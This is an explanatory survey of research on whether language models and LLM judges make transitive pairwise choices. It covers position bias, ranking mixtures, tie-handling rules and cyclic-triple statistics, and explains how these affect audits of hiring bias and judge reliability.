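Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, on four tasks. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the larger of two US cities, and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 options, or 1,225 pairs. The models answered each question repeatedly in four wordings, with the options in both orders and labelled with random letters.

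Chawla and colleagues first measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the options by their average win rate and examined every set of three, with i at the top, j in the middle and k at the bottom. The shortfall for each set is:

max(max(P(i over j), P(j over k)) − P(i over k), 0)

If i beats j 80% of the time, j beats k 70% of the time, and i beats k 65% of the time, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. A set that meets the condition has a shortfall of zero. The researchers averaged the shortfall over all the sets.

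Random variation produces some shortfall even when the condition holds, so the researchers also measured the shortfall in simulated answers. They first estimated how the chance of winning depends on the difference between two options' average win rates, assuming only that a larger difference never lowers the chance. They then used a single ranking to generate 1,000 sets of answers. The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task.

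Changes in wording or order did not explain the result. When the researchers repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, the excess shortfall remained for every model and task. But its size varied greatly. The typical excess was 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas and 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is far too small to matter in practice.

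The test rules out a single set of scores only if noise affects each option independently. This assumption can fail if some pairs are easier to compare than others. For example, a model may be more consistent when two people differ only in age than when they also differ in sex and profession. It could then violate strong stochastic transitivity even though its majority choices fit one ranking. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this kind of noise from a mixture of rankings.

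To look for a mixture of rankings, the researchers fitted a model with up to five sets of Bradley–Terry scores. For each answer, this model selects one set at random, where some sets can be more likely than others, and applies the formula with lapses. The researchers summarised the results as an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if all answers come from the same ranking and 2 if they come from two rankings equally often.

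| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

Adding rankings to the mixture always helps it fit answers the researchers have already seen. They therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single ranking did. It improved predictions most for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations.

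The individual figures are less certain. The fitting procedure did not converge properly for four of the 28 combinations. In tests on artificial data, it was also less accurate with five rankings than with fewer. A figure of 4.9 is close to the maximum of five, so it may mean only that a few rankings could not describe the model's answers.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that language models, having learned from millions of writers with conflicting values, may draw on different values in different answers. They call this interpretation a "parliament of thoughts", and the moral dilemmas give it some support. When the researchers fitted the same mixture of rankings to human answers, 59% of the answers came from a ranking that favors children and pregnant women, and 26% from one that favors law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar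 to the more common human one. Gemma 3 12B had two rankings that matched neither human ranking, and its overall ranking had almost no correlation with that of Gemma 4 31B.

The factual tasks are a problem for this interpretation, because which city is larger doesn't depend on people's values. Four of the seven models still seemed to use at least two rankings of city populations. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's rankings put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its main ranking put Denver 41st. Denver is the 19th-largest city in the country. Chawla and colleagues attribute such cases to "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items.

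The same confusion could affect the results for moral dilemmas. OLMo 3 7B had twice as many effective rankings for city populations as for moral dilemmas, so the number of rankings is not a good measure of conflicting values. The researchers also combined the answers to all four wordings when they fitted the mixture. Only some wordings included an instruction to play a role, so some of the rankings may be specific to particular wordings. Fitting the mixture to each wording separately would test this. Another check would be to look for sets of three options that clearly violate the triangle inequality, because no mixture of rankings can produce such a violation.

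Even if a mixture of rankings explains a model's cycles, one of those rankings may be biased. For example, a hiring model could rank candidates by merit in three-quarters of its answers and put every man above every woman in the rest.

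## Can the way options are presented cause cycles?

Suppose a judge model picks the first option in the prompt whenever it rates two candidates about equally. An auditor asks it to choose between A and B, then B and C, then C and A. It picks A, B and C in turn, which forms a cycle even though it rates all three about equally.

The auditor can find the cause by swapping the order of the options in every pair. Given B and A, C and B, and A and C, the model picks B, C and A. All three choices have reversed, so the cycle now runs the other way. If the cycle had come from the candidates, the model would have picked the same winners.

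How often such a model produces cycles depends entirely on how the auditor lists the pairs.

| Listing order | Choices of a model that always picks the first option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A or B, B or C, C or A | A, B, C | Always a cycle |
| A or B, B or C, A or C | A, B, A | Always fits the ranking A, B, C |
| Random for each pair | Vary | A cycle 25% of the time |

With random orders, the rate is the same as for coin tosses, so counting cycles cannot distinguish this model from one that guesses.

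Zhao and colleagues had five models compare the four answers to each of 1,140 multiple-choice questions, two at a time. They asked about every pair in both orders but calculated transitivity separately for each order, so a model that always picked the answer listed first would have scored 100%. The models scored between 89% and 97%, compared with 59% for random answers. As the first section showed, the same models often changed their pick when the order changed, so position bias may account for part of those high scores.

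A slight leaning towards the first option can also produce cycles. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent it with an extra term, β:

P(A over B, with A listed first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + β)))

If the auditor lists the pairs as A or B, B or C, and C or A, the score differences around the cycle still cancel, but β is added three times. The model is then e^(3β) times as likely to pick A over B, B over C, and C over A as it is to produce the reverse cycle.

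The models in Rozado's hiring study picked the first candidate 63.5% of the time. If an auditor always listed the predicted winner first, a model with this bias choosing among three equally good candidates would produce the predicted cycle about 26% of the time and its reverse about 5% of the time, or roughly 51 and 10 times in 200 sets. The imaginary audit in the previous section found 40 predicted cycles and 10 reverse ones, so position bias alone could explain that result if the auditor ordered the candidates this way. The mistake is easy to make because putting the winner first is the natural way to write the prediction down.

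### What averaging over both orders leaves

Averaging over both orders cancels the leaning toward the first position. That position helps A in one order and helps B by the same amount in the other, so A's average win rate exceeds 50% only if A has the higher score. This remains true if the leaning is stronger for some pairs than for others. If a model fits the formula, its majority choices after averaging therefore follow a ranking, apart from chance errors.

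However, the average makes preferences look weaker than they are. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study of whether models favour text written by other models, gives the example of a model that picks the first text in 80% of its answers, regardless of who wrote it. In the other 20%, it picks the AI-written text 90% of the time. Its average preference for AI-written text is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%. By the same reasoning, Rozado's figure of 56.9% for women would correspond to about 59% in the choices that position did not decide.

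If position decides every answer, each candidate wins in one of the two orders, regardless of how the model would otherwise rank them. An employer who randomises the order will then treat men and women equally as groups, but chance will decide each individual comparison.

If the auditor instead discarded every pair in which the winner changes with the order, they would probably lose the most useful evidence along with the position bias. Cunningham and de Quidt's test relies on close pairs, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias was concentrated where the two options had nearly the same value to the model.

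### Position bias depends on quality

Models sometimes lean towards the second option instead. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had three small models choose between résumés for four professions and between paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four levels of quality and paired options from the same level. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The table shows how often the models chose the first résumé at a temperature of 1, where answers vary between attempts.

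| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the models chose among three options, they again favoured the first at the highest quality level and mostly moved to later ones as quality fell. Two of the models, however, sometimes preferred the middle option. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle of three plain colours, and it favoured the middle résumé at three of the four quality levels. Llama 3 8B did not favour the middle. Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard learned from its training data, which would help the first option if it is above the standard and hurt it if it is below. They acknowledge that this does not explain the preference for the middle.

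Because the position the model favours shifts with the candidates' quality, a cycle could arise even if the auditor always lists the candidates in the same order. Suppose the order is A, B, C, and B is slightly better than A and C. Pairs that include B are just good enough for the model to favour the first candidate, but when A is paired with C, it favours the second. The model then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Swapping the order within every pair would reverse this cycle too.

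Larger models show less position bias on questions that have a right answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions between four positions. When the models answered directly, accuracy varied by 15 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and by 8 for DeepSeek-V4, a very large one. Telling DeepSeek-V4 to think step by step reduced the variation to 1.5 points. But with the same prompt, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, another large model, still varied by 21 points in Chinese, compared with less than 4 in English.

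These results may not apply to choices between equally good options, which have no right answer. Yin and colleagues repeated the colour test with Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model than the other three. It picked the first colour 91% of the time at the highest quality level and 2% of the time at the lowest.

### Does order matter more than gender?

Yin and colleagues also had the models compare men with women, using the same résumés. For each level of quality, they recorded how often the model chose the candidate in the position it had favoured when both candidates were of the same gender.

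| Model | Candidate in the favoured position won | Woman won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.8% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 84.3% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3% or 86.5% | 61% |

Yin and colleagues compared the effects of order and gender using Cohen's h, a standard measure of how far a share is from 50%. The effect of order was about nine times that of gender for GPT-4o-mini, four times for Claude 3 Haiku and twice for Llama 3 8B. However, the paper gives two figures for Llama, and its breakdown by quality supports the higher one, which would make Llama's ratio nearly four.

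Position bias can hide a gender preference, so these ratios do not mean that gender hardly matters to the models. When Claude 3 Haiku compared two weak résumés, it chose the second almost every time, so women won about half the time. When it compared two of the best résumés, position had little influence, and women won 71% of the time. The model's preference for women may have been weaker when the résumés were weak, but its position bias would have hidden that preference either way. An auditor who tested only weak résumés could wrongly conclude that the model had no gender bias.

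Individual names also mattered. Claude 3 Haiku picked Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons, although both names suggest a White American man. In choices among three candidates, Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Nicole Harris eight, whereas each name would have won about 32 times if names made no difference. The comparison of men with women used only four names for each gender, so part of the gap it found may reflect those particular names.

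### Can position override a preference?

Position does little harm if it only breaks ties, because either candidate would be an acceptable choice. Yin and colleagues tested whether position can also override a preference. They asked about each pair in both orders, at temperature 0 and then many times at temperature 1.

| Preference | At temperature 0 | At temperature 1, both orders combined |
|---|---|---|
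| Robust | The same option wins in both orders | That option wins more than half the time |
| Fragile | Position decides | One option wins more than half the time |
| None | Position decides | Each option wins half the time |

A model has a fragile preference if, for example, it values one option at 5 and the other at 5.1, but adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the first option always wins. When random noise shifts the difference between the two values by up to 0.4 in either direction, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

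The researchers asked 600 questions about each of 12 pairs of colours and 12 pairs of résumés, all chosen because the models had no consistent favourite. They found a significant preference in eight of the colour pairs and five of the résumé pairs. The largest was Llama 3 8B's preference for one mediocre résumé, which it chose 66% of the time. In such cases, a model at temperature 0 will pick the less preferred option whenever that option is in the position the model tends to choose.

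The test can miss a preference if position bias is too strong. GPT-4o-mini picked whichever of the two best résumés was listed first practically every time, even at temperature 1, so each résumé won half the time across both orders. The test would classify this as no preference, but a preference too weak to overcome the position bias would give the same result. The test also used only one wording for each task, so some of the smaller preferences, such as 55% to 45%, might disappear if the question were worded differently.

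### How a third candidate changes the choice

Other candidates in the prompt can also affect a choice between two. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. In one task, the models had to hire a nurse and treat two kinds of experience as equally important. The first candidate had three years of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had six and three. The researchers then added a third candidate with two years of decision-making and five of patient care.

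The third candidate is worse than the first in both respects, so a sensible recruiter would ignore it, but adding such a candidate made the models more likely to hire the one it resembled. This happened in all six occupations for GPT-3.5 and in five of six for GPT-4. The order of the candidates cannot explain the effect, because Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six orders. Warning the models about the effect did not reliably reduce it. Zhao and colleagues found a related problem. When they removed one of four answers from a list, the models they tested changed their ranking of the other three, and the ranking changed most when the removed answer was the correct one.

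An extra candidate could produce a cycle if it changed from one question to the next. A weaker version of A might help A beat B, a weaker version of B might help B beat C, and a weaker version of C might help C beat A. The prompt for a pairwise choice should therefore contain only the two candidates.

The effect can also look like gender bias. GPT-3.5 gave the stronger candidate a bigger boost when the weaker version had the same gender, though GPT-4 showed no clear difference. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that one gender might also gain by having more applicants, if some of them make others look good by comparison.

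### Biases that swapping cannot remove

Swapping the order of the options does not correct for a model's preference for something that stays with an option, such as its formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judge models and found position bias of no more than 0.04, but style bias of 0.10 to 0.76, mostly in favour of formatted text over plain prose.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, describes a way to find such biases without starting from a list of known ones. The researchers first examine cases where a judge model disagrees with human raters, and look for features that could explain the disagreement. They then take cases where the model and the humans agree, change one feature at a time, and see how often the model's decision changes. They use a regression to estimate each feature's effect and remove it from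 the judgements, without retraining the model.

According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, the researchers drew on 1,830 disagreements from five public datasets. The article's summary gives 28.6% as the average reversal rate across five features of presentation, but its detailed figures show that this was the rate for one feature, rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list. The other rates were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure, which makes the average about 16%. The regression corrected about 32% of the shifts that the researchers attributed to bias.

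A reversal is not always a mistake, because a comprehensive list may be easier to use than the original answer, and the human raters might have changed their minds too.

Like any consistent bias, a preference for lists does not create a cycle if each answer keeps the same format. A cycle can appear if the format changes between comparisons, so that A is a list when compared with B, B is a list when compared with C, and C is a list when compared with A. Consistent formatting can still mislead an auditor looking for group bias. If the women's applications contain more lists than the men's, a preference for lists will look like a preference for women.

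### Controls to run before claiming group bias

An auditor who finds a figure 8 in a hiring model should first ask the model about every pair in both orders and count the cycles separately for each order. If a cycle reverses direction when the options are swapped, it comes from their position; otherwise it needs another explanation.

Balancing the positions does not remove a model's position bias, so the auditor should also measure how much remains. In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten answers that reflected the values of different cultures. Each culture's answers appeared about equally often in every position. Some cultures got more than 15% of their wins from the first position, compared with the 10% expected without position bias. Because the positions were balanced, the researchers judged this effect too small to change their comparison of cultures.

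The auditor should also assign labels at random, independently of the order. A model may favour the label "A" whatever it stands for, and if the woman is always Candidate A, swapping the order will not remove her advantage. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two effects by reversing the numbers attached to a list of options, and found that the models' bias followed the order much more than the numbers. Labels had little effect in Zhao and colleagues' tests either, but checking them takes almost no extra work.

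Tests should use several wordings because a cycle may depend on a particular wording, as Song and colleagues' tests of Llama models suggest. The wordings should also vary the order in which each candidate's qualifications are listed. Valkanova and Yordanov did not vary this order, and they suggest this as a possible reason their models did not always split evenly between two balanced candidates.

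Each question should start a new conversation. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge model that saw examples of earlier verdicts before deciding whether to accept an answer. When most of the examples were acceptances, the model's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than human raters'. An equal skew towards rejection had almost no effect. A model's own earlier choices might influence it in a similar way, or its answers might stay consistent with those choices, which would hide a cycle that separate conversations would reveal.

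An auditor needs 64 questions to test a single figure 8, because each of the four pairs is asked in two orders, with two ways of assigning the labels and four wordings. The auditor also needs to repeat these questions with several names for each gender, using the same formatting for every candidate. If the cycle runs in the same direction throughout, the auditor has reason to test whether it comes from gender.

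## How often do language-model judges contradict themselves?

Published rates of contradiction for judge models run from 0% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in how researchers count. To interpret a rate, readers need to know what counted as a contradiction, how similar the options were and what the researchers used as the denominator.

### Counting cyclic triples

The basic measure is the cyclic-triple rate, the share of three-option sets in which the choices form a cycle. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples among n options, so if d of them are cyclic, the rate is 6d/[n(n − 1)(n − 2)].

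Finding d does not require checking every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, whereas in a cycle each option wins once. An option with s wins beats s(s − 1)/2 pairs of other options, and each of those pairs completes a triple that is not cyclic. Harris and McShane (2024), in *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads*, give the resulting rule, which needs only each option's number of wins:

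d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Kendall and Babington Smith's 1940 paper included a dog's choices between six foods, which R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces. The dog picked meat and chocolate four times each, biscuit, pear and cheese twice each, and apple once. The sum in the formula is 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15, and six foods make 20 triples, so five triples are cyclic. This is 25%, the average for coin tosses. But four of the five cycles include the dog's choice of apple over meat, so only one cycle would remain if it had picked the meat.

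Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistency by comparing it with the largest number of cyclic triples possible:

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n) if n is odd

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n) if n is even

The coefficient is 1 if there are no cycles and 0 if there are as many as possible. Five options can have at most five cyclic triples, so a single cyclic triple gives 0.8. If the choices are random, an average of 2.5 of the ten triples are cyclic, which gives 0.5. The dog had five cyclic triples out of a possible eight, so its coefficient is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. R Documentation labels this "moderate consistency", but choosing between six foods by coin toss also gives 0.375 on average.

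The average coefficient for random choices falls as the number of options grows, to 0.3 with eight options and 0.09 with 30. A coefficient of 0.5 is therefore far better than guessing with 30 options, but no better with five. Random choices among a few options can also score high by luck. By Harris and McShane's formulas, 240 of the 1,024 possible patterns of choice among five options contain at most one cycle, so random choices will score 0.8 or higher about 23% of the time.

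### Contradictions that involve ties

If a judge model can call a tie, each pair has three possible results and each triple has 27 possible patterns. Thirteen of them fit a ranking in which some options may be equal. The other 14 do not, but only two of those are cycles.

| Contradiction | Example | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | A over B, B over C, C over A | 2 |
| One tie | A over B, B over C, A ties with C | 6 |
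| Two ties | A ties with B, B ties with C, A over C | 6 |

When ties are allowed, the 25% baseline no longer applies. A judge that picked a win, a loss or a tie at random, each equally often, would contradict itself in 14 of 27 triples, or 52%. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient doesn't apply either, because ties raise the maximum number of inconsistent triples among four options from two to four (Kułakowski, 2017, *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*). All four triples are inconsistent if A beats B, C beats D and every other pair is a tie. The original formula would then give a coefficient of −1, below its intended minimum of 0.

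The pattern with two ties can also be reasonable. Suppose a judge model treats a one-year difference in experience as too small to matter, but a two-year difference as decisive. It will call a tie between candidates with six and five years, and between candidates with five and four, but pick the candidate with six years over the one with four. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) makes the same point about judges that cannot separate texts of similar quality.

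Six small models compared school texts by how easy they were to read, and student essays by quality. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and a change of winner counted as a tie. The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for every model on both sets of texts, while the rate of contradictions involving ties ran from 3.6% to 29.3%. Gemma 3 4B had the highest rates, mostly because it picked the same winner in both orders for only 22% of the school text pairs and 34% of the essay pairs.

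### Hard and soft contradictions

Xu and colleagues measured contradictions in judges' verdicts on AlpacaEval, the benchmark with a fixed baseline model. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old. For each of the benchmark's 805 instructions, each judge compared the answers of three models, two at a time. The researchers calculated the probability the judge assigned to each verdict, then averaged it over both orders of the answers.

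Their first measure, hard non-transitivity, is a simple percentage:

PNT = instructions with a contradiction / all instructions

An average probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie, so contradictions include those involving ties as well as cycles. The drawback of this measure is that it doesn't reflect how strong a contradiction is. If a judge gives A a 100% chance of beating B and B a 100% chance of beating C, then a 49% chance of A beating C counts the same as a 0% chance.

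The second measure, soft non-transitivity, uses the Bradley–Terry model to predict each probability from the other two. The difference in score between two answers follows from the probability that one beats the other:

s_AB = ln(P(A over B) / (1 − P(A over B)))

If single scores explain the judge's choices, s_AB must equal s_AC − s_BC. The predicted probability is therefore:

P̂(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_AC − s_BC)))

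The paper prints this formula without the first minus sign in the exponent, which would reverse the prediction. The researchers compare the real and predicted probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match. They then average over the three pairs:

SNTD = ⅓ × [JSD(P_AB, P̂_AB) + JSD(P_BC, P̂_BC) + JSD(P_AC, P̂_AC)]

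A positive value does not always mean that the choices contradict each other. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time. A judge that picks A over C only 75% of the time has a soft deviation, although its majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

The table gives the hard measure for three models at a time, with and without the rule that counts close calls as ties.

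| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| A far ahead, B and C close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| A and B close, C far behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo looks several times less consistent than GPT-4-Turbo when ties are allowed, but slightly more consistent when they aren't and the three models being compared are close. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose answers by their position, so averaging its choices over both orders tended to give a result near 50%. The tie rule counts these results as ties, which then lead to contradictions. Without the rule, small leanings decide the winner. Xu and colleagues suspect that these leanings come from other fixed biases,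 such as a preference for longer answers, which would produce a consistent ranking for the wrong reason.

The soft measure needs no tie rule. It was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in all four cases, and rose from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo as the models being judged became more similar.

### Position bias or the judge's own reasoning?

To find out where the contradictions came from, Xu and colleagues sorted the instructions by whether swapping the order of the answers changed the judge's pick in any of the three comparisons. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, at least one pick changed on more than 96% of instructions.

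When GPT-4-Turbo compared the three closely matched models, it picked the same three winners after the order of the answers was swapped on 217 of the 805 instructions. It contradicted itself on one of those 217 instructions (0.5%) and on 67 of the other 588 (about 11%). The researchers attribute contradictions both to position bias and to the judge's own reasoning, which may apply different criteria to different pairs of similar answers, but only one instruction in this comparison is evidence for the second cause.

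The split does not prove that position bias caused the other 67 contradictions either. When two answers are almost equally good, both a change of winner and a contradiction become more likely, so closeness could explain much of the link between them. The researchers got stronger evidence by replacing the average over both orders with the judge's answer to one randomly chosen order. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging produced 17% to 44% fewer contradictions than the random order. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, it produced slightly more because it created so many ties.

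Asking the judge to reason step by step had mixed effects. GPT-4-Turbo kept all three winners on 301 instructions instead of 217, so position mattered less, but its contradictions rose from 68 to 153. A checklist of things to look for, without the reasoning, only reduced contradictions from 68 to 64. Allowing the judge to declare ties while it reasoned lowered contradictions from 153 to 144 if close calls also counted as ties, but raised them from 47 to 92 if they did not.

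### Rankings that change with the baseline

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare 20 models with one another across all the instructions. The average win rates contained no cycles, so contradictions on individual instructions largely cancelled out. One cycle appeared when the researchers used a single random order instead of the average: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

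Even without cycles, the win rates did not fit a single set of scores. GPT-4-Turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 50% of the time, and GPT-4o's beat Claude 3 Opus's 68% of the time. With a single set of scores, GPT-4-Turbo would also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Differences of this size can reorder models of similar quality when the baseline changes. The researchers ranked the 20 models 20 times, using a different one as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Counting exact matches is a strict test, since a model that moves up five places changes the positions of five others.

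A round-robin tournament compares every model with every other and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results, so it needs no baseline. Xu and colleagues compared its rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, using two measures of agreement. Both measures equal 100% when the rankings are identical.

| Method | Spearman correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
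| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, corrected for length | 96.4% | 86.3% |

The Kendall correlation depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a rise from 82.1% to 86.3% means the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13. Correcting for the judge's preference for long answers helped much more, reducing the number from 35 to 17 in AlpacaEval.

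The round robin's smaller gain may come from comparing each model with 19 others instead of one, rather than from handling contradictions better. To reduce the number of comparisons, the researchers designed a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, it needs about five opponents per new model and performed almost as well as the round robin.

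### Scores that conflict with choices

A judge model can also contradict itself by scoring one answer higher and then picking the other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on questions from two benchmarks, asking each to score answers from 1 to 5 and then to choose between two of them. It counted a conflict if the answer with the higher score lost or tied, or if the scores were equal but one answer won. Llama 3.1 70B's scores and choices conflicted on 23% of pairs, and GPT-4o's on 28%.

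Some conflicts are almost inevitable, because a five-point scale gives many different answers the same score. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested seldom called a tie between answers they had scored equally, so they would fail this test most of the time even if they never reversed a ranking.

Using a finer scale does not guarantee that a model's judgements will be consistent. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate preferences in money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The researchers found that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the models' estimates.

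Wang and colleagues also looked for contradictions among the choices themselves. They asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. Triples with two ties accounted for about 85% of the failures of transitivity in one Llama model and about 90% in another. The researchers grouped the remaining failures into a single category, which combined cycles with triples that had one tie.

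Their remedy uses the judge's probabilities in place of its final verdicts. For example, if a judge gives an answer a 62% chance of scoring 3 and a 38% chance of scoring 4, the usual method scores it 3, but the new method takes the average, about 3.4. This separates it from an answer the judge would almost certainly score 3. The researchers also ask the judge for scores on a 100-point scale and convert them back to the original scale.

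For choices, the method adds each verdict's probabilities across the two orders. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and a tie are 70%, 20% and 10% in one order, and 40%, 50% and 10% in the other. The usual procedure records a tie because the winner changed. The new method picks A because its total is 110%, compared with 70% for B and 20% for a tie. An alternative version keeps the verdict from whichever order makes the text more predictable to the judge.

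| Judge | Scores conflict with choices | Sets of five answers with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 54.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 37.0% → 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 15.2% → 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 24.3% → 6.0% |

The large drops in the last column mainly show how many contradictions the old tie rule had created, and are weaker evidence that the judges improved. The share of choices that matched the human-checked answers rose by 1.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 6.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. But a tie counts as wrong whenever one answer is better, so even settling those ties by coin toss would have raised the share.

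### Few cycles, many affected documents

In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) allowed no ties, so every contradiction they counted was a cycle. Their four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles. The judges chose between every pair of an article's summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance separately, three times per pair. On average, between 0.8% and 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion, but between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle.

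The two results are compatible because eight summaries make 56 triples. If each triple had a 2% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others, the chance of at least one cycle would be:

1 − 0.98⁵⁶ ≈ 68%

Triples are not independent, because each pair of summaries belongs to six of them. One odd choice can therefore create up to six cycles for the same article, which leaves fewer cycles for the other articles. The table compares the results for coherence with what we would expect if triples were independent.

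| Judge | Average rate | Articles with a cycle, if independent | Articles with a cycle, observed | Rate for the worst article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 36% | 33% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 55% | 47% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 71% | 50% | 14.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 90% | 50% | 30.4% |

Gupta and Kumar argue that low averages hide how many articles a judge handles inconsistently. The uneven spread of cycles across articles is better evidence for this than the share of articles with at least one cycle, because even a very consistent judge will produce a cycle somewhere among an article's 56 triples. A judge that chose by coin toss would produce at least one for more than 99.9% of articles. Mistral Small 3.1 had no cycles for half the articles, but for one article 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, more than the average of 14 expected from coin tosses.

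The researchers also tried reversing as few choices as possible to make them fit a ranking. Overall, the resulting rankings of the eight summarising systems agreed with human ratings no better than a count of wins. Gupta and Kumar infer that the cycles are noise, not a systematic bias in one direction, but the test cannot establish this. They did not compare each cycle with its reverse, and a consistent bias would leave no cycles to repair. They also do not mention swapping the order of the summaries, so position bias may have created some cycles and hidden others.

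### Why published rates are hard to compare

GPT-4o's rate of self-contradiction is 4.7% in *LFQA-HP-1M* and 24.3% in *TrustJudge*. The *TrustJudge* figure is the share of sets of five answers with any contradiction, including contradictions that involve ties, so the higher rate does not mean that GPT-4o judged worse in that study.

The same choices can pass or fail the test depending on how a researcher treats ties. Suppose a judge picks A over C in both orders, but picks whichever answer comes first when it compares A with B or B with C. A researcher who records the last two comparisons as ties will find a contradiction. One who discards them will have no triple left to test. One who adds up the judge's probabilities for each answer across both orders may find that A narrowly beats B and B narrowly beats C, which fits the ranking A, B, C.

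The difficulty of the comparisons can matter as much as the judge. Brocai and Becker found that GPT-5.4 mini picked the same winner in both orders for 96% of the pairs of school texts that were furthest apart in readability, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. When a changed winner counts as a tie, a dataset full of close pairs will make almost any judge look inconsistent. The subject also matters. With the usual tie rule, Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B contradicted itself on 9% of sets of four answers to science and technology questions and on 23% of sets for writing tasks.

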